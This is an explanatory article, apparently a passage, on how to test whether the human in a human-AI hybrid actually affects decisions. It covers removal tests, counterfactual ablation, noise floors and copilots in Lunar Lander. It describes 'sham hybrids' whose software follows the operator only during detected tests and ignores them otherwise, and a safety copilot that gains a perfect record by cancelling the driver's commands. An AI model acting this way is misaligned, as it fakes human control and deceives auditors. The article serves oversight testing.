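# Testing whether the human part of a human-AI hybrid affects its decisions

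## What the tests are for, and four example hybrids

A human-AI hybrid is a system whose decisions are meant to come from a person and an artificial intelligence (AI) acting together. Examples include a doctor reading scans with a diagnostic program and a paralysed patient using a brain implant to drive a robotic arm. A pure AI receives no human input when it makes a decision, although people chose its training data and goals beforehand. Human input means every signal that passes from the person, or from living tissue, to the rest of the system, such as a click, a typed sentence, a push on a joystick or the firing of nerve cells beside an electrode. Engineers, auditors and regulators can test whether that input changes what the hybrid decides. This is hard to tell by watching, because a person can work hard within a system without affecting its decisions.

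Hybrids vary in how tightly they join the human and the AI. In the loosest arrangement, the AI proposes a decision and a person approves or rejects it. In another, the AI decides the cases where its confidence is high and passes the rest to a person. Schölkopf and Jin (2024), in *Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration*, draw this second design as a causal chain. A model takes in data and produces an answer and a measure of its confidence. If confidence is high, the answer becomes the final decision. Otherwise, a reviewer sees the data and the model's answer and then decides. In shared control, the person and the AI steer at the same time and software blends their commands, as in a car that corrects its driver's steering.

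Of the four hybrids, the brain implant connects the person and the AI most closely. Electrodes pick up a noisy signal of what the person intends, often with too little information to specify a whole movement or sentence, and an AI fills in the rest, much as a phone keyboard completes a word. The better the AI gets at this, the less of the signal it needs. If a camera shows it a table with a single cup, the AI might produce the same reach whatever the electrodes picked up, and a patient who wanted the cup would notice nothing wrong.

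### Why the human part may fall idle

*Cyborg Periods*, a 2023 post from the AI alignment research group ACS, divides the history of any field of work into three stages. Fields pass through them at different times, and some may skip the middle stage or never reach the last. A comment under the post adds an economic definition based on how much of a $1,000 project budget should go to people and how much to AI.

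| Stage | Who performs best | Best use of $1,000 | Examples in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human period | People, with AI at most a small help | All on human labour | Alignment research, high-level decisions in organisations |
| Cyborg period | People and AI together, ahead of either alone | A mix; neither share would drop to zero even if its price changed tenfold | Visual art, programming, trading |
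| AI period | AI; a person adds next to nothing, or does harm | All on AI | Chess, go, shogi |

The middle stage may be short. Axios' *AI's "centaur phase" consumes Silicon Valley* (2026) reports that Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, described software engineering as being in a "centaur phase" and thought it might last only a few years. A centaur is a half-human, half-horse creature of Greek myth. The precedent is chess, where a player with a computer could once beat any computer alone.

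The same comment explains that adding a person can make a system worse, because only an idealised system can always tell which advice to ignore. Suppose the person and the AI disagree on 1,000 cases and the person is right on one of them. A system that could identify that case would gain from listening to the person. Otherwise, it must either follow the person every time, making 999 new mistakes to avoid one, or never follow the person, in which case there is no benefit from paying them.

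One reader objected to chess, the post's example of the last stage, by pointing to correspondence chess, where players have days for each move and may consult any engine (chess program). Some players hold that a person with an engine still beats an engine alone there. A second reader argued that the team cannot be weaker than its engine, because the human can always play the engine's move. A reply agreed, but added that a person who just plays the engine's moves contributes nothing, and that more hardware could probably make up for whatever the best players still add. The first reader then asked for clear evidence that the human share is negligible, and nobody produced any. Published ratings do not settle the question, since engines usually earn theirs in tournaments on equal hardware. A long match between one engine and the same engine with a human partner, on the same machine, would settle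 it, but no one in the exchange cited one.

The existing evidence suggests that the human contribution was once real but has shrunk. Marginal Revolution's *What are humans still good for?* (2013) reported a view among players that the human had stopped adding value at ninety minutes per game but still helped at a day per move. The post *do humans still provide value in correspondence chess* offers a low-confidence guess that people help by telling the engine which opening lines deserve deep analysis. Jon Edwards, who won the 32nd world correspondence championship, gives examples from his own games in *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess* (2023). In one, he says, the engines of the time favoured castling, which led to a drawn ending a pawn up, but he found a rook move that led to a won ending. After much stronger engines built on neural networks arrived, Edwards took the title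 with only two wins, one from a clerical error, and he writes that strong events now regularly end without a win.

In one of his games from that final, Edwards worked out a slow plan to force his opponent to advance a pawn, and carrying it out took 37 moves. He believes the engines could not have foreseen the plan. The game was a draw. If he is right, he changed dozens of moves without, as far as anyone can tell, changing the result. A person can therefore alter a hybrid's decisions without improving its results, and anyone who runs a test has to state which of the two effects it measures.

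Most experiments on human-AI teams measure results. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, pooled 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers on generative AI. On average, people with AI did 0.53 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.35 standard deviations worse than the better of the person alone and the AI alone. The second figure comes from only 171 comparisons, because fewer than one in ten measured the AI working alone. Without that measurement, a comparison can show that AI helps people but not that people help AI. Results also varied widely between experiments, and teams that divided the work into separate subtasks tended to do better, so the average is of little use for judging any particular hybrid.

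Which partner is stronger seems to matter most. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) revisits the same team's earlier meta-analysis, which mostly covered older and simpler AI. In that analysis, the combination beat the human alone by 0.46 standard deviations when the human was the stronger partner, and fell short of the AI alone by 0.54 when the AI was stronger. The paper also cites a trial in which doctors using GPT-4 scored 76% on diagnostic reasoning, doctors without it scored 74%, and GPT-4 alone scored 92%. *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026) gives a smaller example, a judgement task on which people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI alone 73%, and the two together 69%.

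The team in that last case was four points less accurate than the AI alone, so if both faced the same cases, the person changed at least four decisions in every hundred. A firm that runs such a system and sees those figures can recover the four points by ignoring what the person says, while keeping them on the payroll if it has some outside reason to. In this way, a human part that makes decisions worse could plausibly become one that has no effect on them.

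### Why a rule that favours hybrids needs a test

The outside reason could be a rule. Suppose a government wanted people to stay involved in important decisions even after AI could make them without human help, so it gave hybrids some advantage over pure AI, such as a lower tax, lighter licensing requirements, or sole permission to make certain kinds of decision. Such a rule is a proposal, distinct from existing legal requirements for human oversight, such as Article 14 of the EU AI Act, which come with their own tests.

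The case for requiring firms to keep humans in the loop starts from competition. In a 2024 interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast, the host, Dwarkesh Patel, argued that a firm can go no faster than its slowest step, so firms that keep people in the loop will lose to firms that don't. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, replied that if this happened and society still wanted people involved, regulation would have to forbid running a company with no humans in the loop. He added that there was also a practical reason to want people involved, because AI-run firms might do better most of the time but still fail badly in strange situations. Patel objected that enforcing such a rule would require someone to define which processes count as important and then monitor every firm in every country.

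In the talk *Keeping Humans in the Loop*, Schulman (2023) proposed that an AI should have to ask for human approval before any consequential action, such as making a large payment or firing someone. Pressing "Okay" would not be enough. The person would have to understand the reasons, costs and benefits, and the AI might have to teach them the background and quiz them to check. Schulman expected heavy pressure to drop the requirement because it slows things down. He thought its most serious flaw was that regulators might go on to bar AI from work it ought to do.

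A firm has an incentive to fake human influence when that influence does it more harm than good. Let *B* be the value of hybrid status to a firm, *c* the cost of keeping a person at a screen, and *d* the further cost of letting that person affect decisions (delays and errors minus any improvements). Without a test, the firm gains *B* − *c* from a person in name only and *B* − *c* − *d* from a person with real influence. In the cyborg period *d* is negative, so the firm listens to the person with or without the rule. In the AI period, for which the rule exists, *d* is positive, so any firm that wants hybrid status does best by running a sham hybrid, in which it keeps the person but ignores their input.

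If a test catches a sham with probability *p*, and a sham that is caught loses its status, the sham's expected return falls to (1 − *p*)*B* − *c*. Real involvement is then the better choice when *pB* is greater than *d*. For example, if the status is worth $100,000 a year and real involvement costs $30,000 more than a sham, the test must catch more than 30% of shams. A fine would lower that threshold. In a business where a few seconds of human delay are ruinous, *d* may exceed *B*, and a firm facing even a perfect test will then give up the status rather than involve a human.

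Margondai and colleagues make a respectable case against having the rule at all. They warn against adding people to AI workflows as a "compliance gesture", because unstructured human review of a stronger system tends to lower its performance while giving false assurance. They would rather write the requirement as a performance standard for the person and machine together. A test of human influence can remove the false assurance but can't prevent the loss of performance, since a person can pass the test by making decisions worse.

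### Ablation and the counterfactual question

Ablation means disabling or overwriting one component of a system to see how the system behaves without it. Neuroscientists ablated brain tissue long before machine-learning researchers borrowed the word for removing parts of a program. In a hybrid, a tester can ablate the human input by removing it, delaying it, randomising it or replacing it with the output of a model that imitates the person.

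Each of these tests is meant to answer a counterfactual question: would the decision have been different if only the human input had changed? Records of normal operation cannot answer it. Imagine a clinic where a program and a nurse both read the charts of 100 patients. The nurse types yes or no for each, and the clinic admits exactly the 50 for whom she typed yes. The log would be the same whether the program followed her answers or ignored them and reached the same decisions from the charts.

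To tell the two explanations apart, someone has to set the nurse's answer regardless of what the chart shows. Schölkopf and Jin write this as do(*X* = *x*), which means forcing the variable *X* to take the value *x* and letting the consequences run through the rest of the system. The tester reruns the 100 charts with do(*H* = no) for every chart, where *H* is the nurse's answer, using a copy of the program so that no patient is at risk. If the program follows the nurse, it now admits nobody, so the chance of admission under do(*H* = no) is zero. If it ignores her, it admits the same 50 as before, so the chance is one half. In the original log, the chance of admission given that *H* = no was zero under both explanations.

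The tests ask whether the human influences a decision, which is a separate question from who is to blame for it. Schölkopf and Jin use the same methods to assign responsibility, and they can hold an AI responsible for not consulting a human even when doing so would have made no difference. If an AI makes a mistake without flagging the case, and a human reviewer would have made the same mistake, they still hold the AI and the designer of the flagging mechanism responsible, because they think an AI should always consider whether a person could help.

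### Four invented hybrids

We seldom know how much the person in a real hybrid affects its decisions, which makes it hard to judge whether a test has worked. We therefore use four invented hybrids in which the person's effect is known by design. Each decides 1,000 loan applications, approving 500 and rejecting the rest.

In the Idle hybrid, the person reads every application and gives an answer through an implant or a keyboard. The system records her answer but never uses it, and always sends out the AI's answer. An outsider would see someone hard at work and a full log, which might well show her agreeing with most of the decisions, for the same reason as at the clinic.

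In the Switch hybrid, the AI decides each application, but the system doesn't send out the decision until the person presses a confirm button. She can withhold a decision by not pressing the button, but she can't change it. Every decision physically depends on her pressing the button, and she always does.

The Predictable hybrid uses the design in which an AI refers the cases it is unsure of to a person. The AI decides 800 applications itself and sends the other 200 to the person, whose answer becomes the decision. She works from the same file as the AI and judges similar cases in similar ways. A model trained on her past answers reproduces 195 of her 200 answers.

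The Informed hybrid also gives 800 cases to the AI and 200 to the person, so counting cases would not distinguish it from the Predictable hybrid. But this person decides her 200 using facts the AI lacks. She may have phoned an employer, or heard that the largest factory in a town is about to close. A model of her decisions correctly predicts only 120 of the 200, compared with about 100 for coin tosses.

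## Setting up a fair test

### Routes from the person to the system

Before blocking any input, a tester has to list every way the person can affect the hybrid. The loan officer in the Informed hybrid types an answer, but she may also add notes to the file, choose which application to open first, or take so long that the system moves on without her. A tester who blocks only the typed answer and sees no change still doesn't know whether the notes have an effect. The list should also include any training the AI had on her earlier answers, which isn't human input but can explain why the AI agrees with her.

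With a brain implant, the other routes run through the body. In *Intracortical brain-computer interface for navigation in virtual reality in macaque monkeys*, Saussus, De Schrijver and colleagues (2026) put electrodes in the movement areas of three monkeys' brains so the monkeys could steer a sphere through a virtual world. A decoder, the program that turns nerve signals into commands, set the sphere's velocity. To check whether small muscle movements explained the commands, the team recorded muscle activity in two of the monkeys. Its correlation with the decoded velocities stayed between −0.20 and 0.13, so the muscles had little to do with the steering.

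The tester then chooses which connection to cut. In the referral design that Schölkopf and Jin draw, one arrow runs from the AI's answer to the reviewer and another from the reviewer to the final decision. Cutting the second arrow removes the reviewer's influence, while cutting the first only hides the AI's advice from her, which tests whether she needs the AI. A sensible default is to cut every route out of the person at once, whatever value replaces the missing signals, and to restore the routes one at a time if something changes. The routes need separate tests because their effects can differ. In the Switch hybrid, blocking the confirm button stops all 1,000 decisions, while blocking everything else the person does changes none of them.

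### Changed decisions and changed results

The decision change rate is the share of cases on which the intact and the altered hybrid decide differently. The outcome effect is the difference in how good their results are. Suppose that each of *n* decisions is a yes or a no, and either right or wrong. If the human input turns *g* wrong decisions into right ones and *b* right decisions into wrong ones, then

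decision change rate = (*g* + *b*) / *n*

outcome effect on accuracy = (*g* − *b*) / *n*

Decision change rate and effect on accuracy can rank people in opposite orders. For example, one loan officer might change 200 of 1,000 decisions, correcting 90 wrong ones and making 110 correct ones wrong, while another changes only 10, all of them from wrong to right. The first officer has the higher decision change rate, 20% against 1%, but lowers accuracy by 2 percentage points, while the second raises it by 1 point.

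In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) analysed a trial covering 1,891 first arrests in the bail court of Dane County, Wisconsin. Chance determined whether the judge saw a risk score's recommendation of either cash bail or release without a deposit. Seeing the recommendation raised the share of decisions that matched it from 69.9% to 75.5%, but did not significantly change the judge's error rate. The trial switched the AI's input on and off, rather than the human's, but the same arithmetic applies.

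The right measure depends on the purpose of the test. The decision change rate suits a rule meant to keep people involved in decisions, while a hospital deciding whether to pay for a second reader needs the outcome effect. The outcome effect is harder to measure because it requires knowing the right answer. A lender may wait years to learn whether a borrower repays, and never learns whether a rejected applicant would have repaid.

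### The four arms

A full test of a hybrid compares four conditions, or arms: the human alone, the AI alone, both together, and neither. The "neither" arm is a trivial rule, such as approving everyone.

| Missing arm | What the tester cannot conclude |
|---|---|
| Neither | Whether either part beats a trivial rule |
| Human alone | Whether the AI adds anything to the person |
| AI alone | Whether the person adds anything to the AI |
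| Both | Whether the two help or hinder each other when joined |

Testers most easily forget the "neither" arm, in which a trivial rule replaces both the human and the AI. Suppose the human alone, the AI alone and the two together each make the right decision on 80% of loans. If the trivial rule gets only 50% right, either part can do the job by itself, so removing one doesn't lower accuracy. But if 80% of applicants repay, a rule that approves everyone also gets 80% right, and the results give no evidence that either part has any skill.

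Adding an AI-alone arm can reverse a test's verdict on the hybrid. *Beyond "AI Helps Humans"* (Khosravi and Huo, 2026) reanalysed 8,723 readings of chest X-rays and possible melanomas in six settings. In all six, clinicians with AI scored better on average than clinicians alone but worse than the AI alone. The paper also cites a coding benchmark on which the AI alone solved 0.67% of tasks, people alone 18.89%, and the two together 31.11%.

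The "both" arm has to combine the human and the AI as the real system does. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) compared several ways of combining them in an online fact-checking experiment. The best design referred some cases to people and showed them the AI's estimate. It was more accurate than letting the AI decide every case, so the people were contributing, but hiding the AI's estimate from them made no detectable difference. A tester who tried only that change might have concluded that the partnership was worthless, when its value came from how it divided the cases between people and the AI.

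### Getting several arms from one trial

Running every arm on every case is expensive, and the law may forbid an AI from deciding court cases alone. Ben-Michael and colleagues show how to compare three of the arms with a trial that randomises only whether the human sees the AI's recommendation. The software computes a recommendation for every case, even when the judge doesn't see it.

A judge who demands cash bail never finds out how the arrestee would have behaved if released without it, so we can't observe how often the judge demands bail needlessly, with or without the AI's recommendation. But because cases were assigned at random, the two groups should contain about the same share of people who would have behaved well. If the share the judge correctly releases is 3 percentage points higher with the recommendation, the share needlessly required to post bail must be 3 points lower. The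 trial can therefore estimate the difference in error rates between the human alone and the human with AI, though not either rate by itself.

The trial gives only a range for how the AI would perform alone. When the score recommends release and the judge demands bail, nobody knows what the defendant would have done if released without bail, so the analysis calculates the best and worst possible results. The range is narrow when the judge's decisions usually match the score's recommendations. In Dane County it was narrow enough to show that the score alone would have demanded needless bail substantially more often than the judge did. The method works for any rule a computer can apply to each case, so a trivial rule could serve as the fourth arm.

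These results assume that the recommendation affects the arrestee only through the judge's decision, and that seeing the score in one case does not affect how the judge decides the next. The first assumption fails if the judge mentions the score in court and the arrestee behaves differently as a result. A tester who wants only the AI-alone decision change rate can avoid the problem of missing outcomes, because software can compute the AI's decision whether or not anyone acts on it.

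Khosravi and Huo instead rerun only some cases with the human alone or the AI alone. They first run a small pilot in which the team, the human alone and the AI alone all handle every case, to learn where the results of the solo runs are hard to predict. Those cases get a higher chance of a rerun, and expensive ones get a lower chance. They then predict a result for every case and use the reruns to correct the predictions. A correction from a case with a one-in-five chance of a rerun counts five times, to represent similar cases that were not rerun. In simulations where one comparison was much harder to settle than the other, the method correctly found 77% of the time that the team beat both alternatives, compared with 65% for a standard method on the same budget. When the comparisons were equally hard, it did worse than the standard method, at 39% against 44%.

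### Replaying old cases or testing live

A replay feeds logged cases through a copy of the hybrid with the human input altered, so the original and the copy handle identical cases. It takes few resources, harms nobody, and works well for separate loan applications.

Replay fails when one decision changes the situation for the next. For example, when a driver and an AI steer a car together, the log might show the driver steering right to correct a drift to the left. If the altered system doesn't drift, replaying that correction sends the car off the road, and the driver's later recorded inputs no longer fit the car's position. The same can happen with loans if the lender has a fixed budget, since approving one applicant leaves less money for the next.

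Saussus and colleagues saw such a gap when they replayed their monkeys' recorded brain signals through the same decoder, which hit fewer targets in replay than the monkeys had hit live. They attribute this mainly to timing. In the live system, commands took 50 to 100 milliseconds to appear on the screen, and the monkeys had adjusted to that variable delay, while the replay updated at a fixed 50 milliseconds. The intact and altered systems therefore need to be either both run live or both replayed, because a tester who compared a live intact system with a replayed altered one would blame the alteration for a loss that replay causes by itself.

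One compromise is to restart the altered hybrid from each logged moment and compare only its next decision. This gives a usable decision change rate but doesn't measure how changes build up. Another is to simulate the person's reactions with a model. In *Principled BCI Decoder Design and Parameter Selection Using a Feedback Control Model*, researchers fitted a model of this kind to three people with brain implants, and it predicted how their cursor control would change under new decoder settings. The test result then depends on how accurate the model is. If neither method is good enough, the tester has to run the altered system live, in a setting where a mistake can do no damage.

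### Freezing the AI or letting it adapt

Freezing the AI's weights (the numbers it learned in training) lets a test measure how much the present system relies on the person, which is what an auditor needs to know when checking whether a hybrid made this year's decisions. A firm deciding whether to replace the person needs a test in which the AI keeps learning. In a long test, the AI may learn to compensate for the missing input, so the result shows how much the system would lose if the person left for good and it had time to adjust.

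Freezing also shows which partner is learning. Saussus and colleagues trained their decoder while the monkeys watched a moving sphere for about seven minutes, then left it unchanged. Performance improved within 37% of sessions on the first two tasks, and since the decoder could not have learned anything, the improvement presumably came from the monkeys. (It declined in 20% of sessions.)

A result from a frozen system applies only to the version tested. In *Less is more* (Alcolea, Ma and colleagues, 2025), 48 people controlled a cursor through a simulated brain implant, which turned their finger movements into artificial nerve signals. Each person used one of four decoders to translate those signals into cursor movements. The group with the best decoder hit 93% of targets, compared with 26% for the group with the worst. A software update could therefore change how much of a person's intention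 gets through.

A test cannot hold the person constant, because people change as they use a tool. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance and found that only 51 dealt with this change. Many trials decide at random, for each case, whether the person gets the tool's help. A doctor who gets alerts on a random half of patients may come to trust or ignore them, and this changes how the doctor handles both halves. The results then do not show how a doctor would decide if the tool were always available or never available.

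Their alternative assigns people rather than cases. Some always have the tool, some never do, and others start or stop using it at staggered times. This separates the effect of first using the tool from the effect of getting used to it. Suppose doctors' error rate falls by 4 points when they first use a tool, then rises by 6 points with long use. The total effect is a 2-point increase, which a short trial would miss. The results of people who stop using the tool show whether it has weakened or improved their own skill.

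The same problem arises when the tester switches the human input on and off. A loan officer who notices that half her answers have no effect may stop reading the files, and her later answers will look useless even when the system follows them. Keeping each operator or each week in a single condition avoids mixing the conditions, but requires more people or a longer trial for the same precision.

### The noise floor

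Many AI systems give different answers when run twice on the same case. The noise floor is the share of decisions that change between two runs of the unaltered hybrid, and the tester has to measure it before altering anything. Suppose two unaltered runs differ on 4% of 1,000 loans, and an altered run differs from an unaltered one on 4.5%. The margin of error on that half-point gap is nearly 2 points either way, so the test hasn't shown that the alteration affected the decisions.

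Noise floors vary widely. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) asked two small OpenAI models which of two answers was better, 50 times for each of 29 questions. On average, 13.6% of verdicts went against the model's own majority verdict, and two single runs would disagree at least that often. This was a hard test of consistency, because the answers were deliberately close in quality and their order varied between runs. By contrast, *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026) describes sending 50 questions twice to each of five models built for making decisions. Four repeated every choice, and the fifth repeated 96%.

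The tester should measure the noise floor separately for confident and unsure cases, because an average can hide where the noise is. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) traces run-to-run differences in language models to tiny variations in the probability the model gives each possible next word. These variations are negligible when the probability is close to 0 or 1 and significant when it is between 0.2 and 0.8. In a hybrid that refers unsure cases to a person, the noise will probably be worst around the cases the person decides. A case near the confidence cutoff may even go to the person in one run and not in the next.

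Repeating each case and taking the majority verdict reduces the noise. In Yagubyan's data, 11 runs were enough on average for the majority to match the 50-run verdict with 95% probability. But a hybrid that normally runs once per case is noisier than the majority verdict, so the tester should also report the single-run figures. In a live test, the person adds noise too, since the same loan officer may decide the same case differently on Monday and Friday.

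### How many trials

Suppose the noise floor is zero, the tester alters the human input in *n* randomly chosen cases, and no decision changes. The true decision change rate, *p*, might still be above zero. The chance of seeing no change in *n* independent cases is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The largest *p* that would still produce this result at least 5% of the time satisfies

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so

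*p* ≈ 3 / *n*

If 300 trials produce no changes, the tester can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 3/300, or 1%. Statisticians call this the rule of three. Drug researchers use it to put an upper limit on the risk of a side effect that no patient in a trial has had, and *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that it also applies to subgroups. If the AI was unsure about only 60 of the 300 loans, the upper limit for those loans is 3/60, or 5%.

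Even if the person changes fewer than 1% of decisions, those few may be the ones that matter most. A person might change only one decision in 10,000, but that change might prevent a disaster. A random sample of 300 cases would have a 97% chance of containing no such decision. The tester would need about 30,000 cases for a 95% chance of including at least one. Measuring a rare rate precisely takes far more. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* that estimating an error rate of one in 100,000, with a standard error a tenth of that size, takes about 10 million random trials.

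The remedy is to test rare and contested cases more often, then weight the results to correct for the oversampling. Contested cases might be those where the AI's confidence is low or where the logs show the person disagreeing with it. Suppose a lender handles 1,000,000 applications, 10,000 of them contested, and the person changes the decision in 100 of the contested ones. In 1,800 random tests, there is an 84% chance of seeing no change. If 1,500 of those tests instead go to contested applications and 300 to the rest, about 15 decisions should change. That is 1% of the contested cases tested, and contested cases are 1% of all applications, so the estimated overall rate is 1 in 10,000, which matches the true rate.

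Kim and colleagues used a more automatic version to measure how often language models fail school maths problems built from templates. Their program first samples problems evenly, then favours ones similar to those that caused errors. This worked because the errors clustered. In three of their examples, a single value in the template, such as the fraction 2/7, accounted for more than 80% of a model's errors. In the best case, the method needed 156 times fewer runs than random sampling. A person's influence may cluster in the same way if the AI requests human input only when its confidence is low, but the tester has to check this.

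Weighting can make the estimate less reliable. In the lender example, each of the 300 ordinary applications stands for 3,300 others, so a single change among them would add 3,300 to the estimated total. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) warns that such estimates vary greatly when a few events carry most of the weight, and that they miss events the altered sample rarely includes. Even if none of the 300 changes, by the rule of three up to 1% of ordinary decisions, or 9,900 loans, could still depend on the person. Testing contested cases more heavily is therefore a good way to find human influence, but showing that there is none elsewhere still takes a large sample of ordinary cases.

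### Hiding the test

An operator who knows that a case is a test may read it more carefully than usual. A firm running a sham hybrid has more to gain from spotting tests, because it could have its software follow the operator during tests and ignore the operator the rest of the time. The tester should choose test cases at random, keep the list secret from both the operator and the firm, and mix the tests with ordinary work. Test files must also look ordinary, since software could pick out an odd file number or a batch that arrives at midnight.

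In the bail trial, arrestees did not know whether the judge had seen the score, but the judge did, and that knowledge may have affected the decision. A change is easier to hide if the person's input is ignored only after they submit it. The loan officer sees her usual screen and types her usual answer, and the system records it but does not use it. Wang and Baiocchi describe the reverse, in which an algorithm runs and logs advice that nobody sees.

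Cutting off live control is harder to disguise, because a person steering an arm soon notices when it stops responding. When a target jumped in the virtual world that Saussus and colleagues built, two monkeys took on average 0.7 and 1.1 seconds to redirect the sphere. If people react at a similar speed, a cut of a few tenths of a second could end before the operator responds to it, but a longer one would change what the operator does next. Operators can agree beforehand that some unspecified trials will be tests. Afterwards, the tester can ask them to guess which trials were tests. If they guess better than chance, the tests weren't properly hidden.

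## Removing or delaying the human input

### The removal test

In a removal test, the tester runs the intact hybrid on a set of cases and records its decisions, then cuts every route from the person to the rest of the system and runs the same cases again. The tester counts how many decisions change, including any that the system no longer makes. If the count is no higher than the noise floor, the test has found no effect of the human input on those cases.

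A system needs a fallback for when its human input is missing. A loan system might send out the AI's best guess, reject the application, or wait until somebody answers. An auditor who wants to know how the system behaves when its operator is away should leave the existing fallback in place.

Removing the human input changes none of the Idle hybrid's 1,000 decisions. The Switch hybrid has no fallback, so it issues nothing, and all 1,000 decisions count as changed. The Predictable and Informed hybrids fall back on the AI's own guess. If that guess agrees with the person's answer in half of the 200 unsure cases, removal changes 100 decisions in each hybrid.

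By this measure, a person who only presses a button has ten times as much influence as a person who decides 200 hard cases. The removal test also gives the same score to a loan officer who has phoned the applicant's employer and to one whose answers a model could reproduce almost perfectly.

The button-presser's score depends heavily on the fallback. The table shows how many decisions each hybrid changes or withholds if the tester imposes the same fallback on all four hybrids, assuming the person approves half of her 200 cases.

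| Fallback | Idle | Switch | Predictable | Informed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Send out the AI's answer | 0 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Reject the application | 0 | 500 | 100 | 100 |
| Wait for the person | 0 | 1,000 | 200 | 200 |

A firm that wants to look dependent on its staff can build a system that stops working without their input. The tester should therefore choose the fallback for missing input, and count withheld decisions separately from reversed ones. Sending out the AI's answer is usually the most informative fallback, because the firm would do the same if it dismissed the person. None of the fallbacks in the table distinguishes the Predictable hybrid from the Informed one.

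### Early experiments with an AI copilot

With shared control, it is also hard to decide what counts as no input. A centred joystick may mean that the pilot has let go or wants to stay still.

*Shared Autonomy via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Reddy, Dragan and Levine, 2018) reports an early experiment on AI copilots, programs that correct a pilot's commands. Twelve people played Lunar Lander, a video game in which the player lands a spacecraft between two flags. The copilot received the craft's position, speed and tilt but not the location of the flags. When a player pressed no key, the copilot took whatever action it rated best. A player who wanted the engines off had to press a separate key.

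The copilot worked by estimating the value of each of six possible actions, discarding the poor ones, and taking whichever of the rest was closest to the pilot's command. It kept an action *a* if

*Q*′(*a*) ≥ (1 − *α*) *Q*′(*a*\*)

where *Q*′ is the estimated value of an action above that of the worst one, *a*\* is the best action, and *α* is a number between 0 and 1. At *α* = 1 the pilot could do anything, and at *α* = 0 only the best action was left.

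Even at *α* = 0 the pilot had influence, because the copilot also used the pilot's command as evidence when it estimated the values. One simulated pilot never used the main engine and only fired the side thrusters to move towards the landing site. It did best at *α* = 0, where its commands served only as information. A tester who overrode the pilot's commands but still let the copilot use them as evidence would have removed only the pilot's direct control, leaving its influence on the copilot's estimates.

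Reddy and colleagues tested the human alone, the copilot alone and the two together. The pair landed in the right place significantly more often than either did alone, but also crashed significantly more often than the copilot alone. Removing the person would therefore have reduced both crashes and correct landings. A simulated pilot with slow reactions succeeded in 15.0% of its flights, the copilot alone in 2.6%, and the two together in 28.7%.

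The copilot's success rate when flying alone depended on how it was trained. In a separate set of 100 flights per pairing, a copilot trained with no pilot succeeded 2% of the time. One trained with the side-thruster pilot succeeded 18% of the time, and one trained with the slow pilot never succeeded. A firm could therefore make its staff look indispensable by comparing the team with the AI that performs worst alone.

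The test result can also depend on when the human input is cut. In a smaller trial, four people flew a real drone that had to land on a pad with its camera pointing at a particular object, such as a red chair. The copilot had the position of the pad, but only the person knew which object to film. People turned the drone towards the object first and then left most of the flying to the copilot. Cutting their input halfway through the flight would probably have made little difference, although the flight could not have succeeded without their earlier input.

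Some copilots are designed to leave the choice of destination to the human. Schaff and Walter (2020), in *Residual Policy Learning for Shared Autonomy*, trained one to add the smallest correction that would keep the craft safe. They penalised large corrections because a program that only has to avoid collisions can cancel the driver's commands and keep the car still. Such a program would have an excellent safety record, but its driver would have no more influence than the person in the Idle hybrid.

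### Late commands and missing goals

In *To the Noise and Back*, Yoneda, Sun and colleagues (2023) built a copilot and could set how much it depended on the pilot with a single number. The copilot was a diffusion model, the kind of AI many image generators use to turn random noise into a picture. It learned from an expert program's flights to many landing sites, and it never received the location of the pilot's intended site.

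At each step, the system mixes noise into the pilot's command:

noisy command = √*ā* × command + √(1 − *ā*) × noise

The model then removes the noise a little at a time, which moves the command towards something the expert might have done. The number *ā* starts near 1 and shrinks with each of up to 50 rounds of added noise. *γ* is the share of the 50 rounds that the system uses. The pilot's command goes through unchanged when *γ* = 0 and is completely lost in the noise when *γ* = 1. Setting *γ* to 1 amounts to a removal test because the copilot then flies as if there were no pilot.

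Yoneda and colleagues paired the copilot with several simulated pilots. The noisy pilot was the expert with 30% of its commands replaced by random ones. At each step, the laggy pilot had an 85% chance of repeating its last command instead of taking a new one from the expert. The table gives the share of Lunar Lander flights that ended on the correct pad. Each figure is based on 300 flights.

| Simulated pilot | No copilot | Copilot at *γ* = 0.4 | Copilot at *γ* = 1, pilot's input erased |
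|---|---|---|---|
| Does nothing | 0.0% | 27.0% | 28.0% |
| Noisy | 20.7% | 68.0% | 29.0% |
| Laggy | 21.3% | 75.0% | 26.3% |
| Expert | 77.7% | 78.7% | 29.3% |

With the copilot at *γ* = 0.4, delaying the pilot's commands made little difference. The laggy pilot came within 4 points of the expert, a gap that chance could easily produce in 300 flights. Losing the pilot's knowledge of the goal lowered the success rate by about 50 points, as the expert's row shows. Without the expert's input, the copilot could still fly, crashing or leaving the area in only 15% of flights, but it mostly failed to land on the right pad.

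The copilot could make up for bad timing because it had learned how to fly. It had no substitute for the pad's location, which a late command still conveyed because the pad did not move. A moving target would presumably have made lateness more costly. The delays were also short. A pilot that repeats itself 85% of the time holds each command for about seven steps on average, or roughly an eighth of a second at the 50 steps per second that Reddy and colleagues report for the game. That was still enough to make the laggy pilot crash or leave the area in 77% of its flights without the copilot. (The same table can be used to divide credit between pilot and copilot, which the section on Shapley values does.)

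The table also includes two ways of removing the pilot's input. A pilot that does nothing sends a stream of zeros, which the copilot treats as commands, while *γ* = 1 erases the command. The two gave nearly the same result in Lunar Lander but differed in a task where a robot arm pushed a block into one of two zones. The expert with the copilot reached the correct zone 94.7% of the time. Erasing the expert's input lowered this to 51.0%, about chance, while sending zeros instead lowered it to 40.7%. A tester who used zeros would therefore have put the pilot's contribution at 54 percentage points instead of 44.

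### Real pilots and a pilot that does nothing

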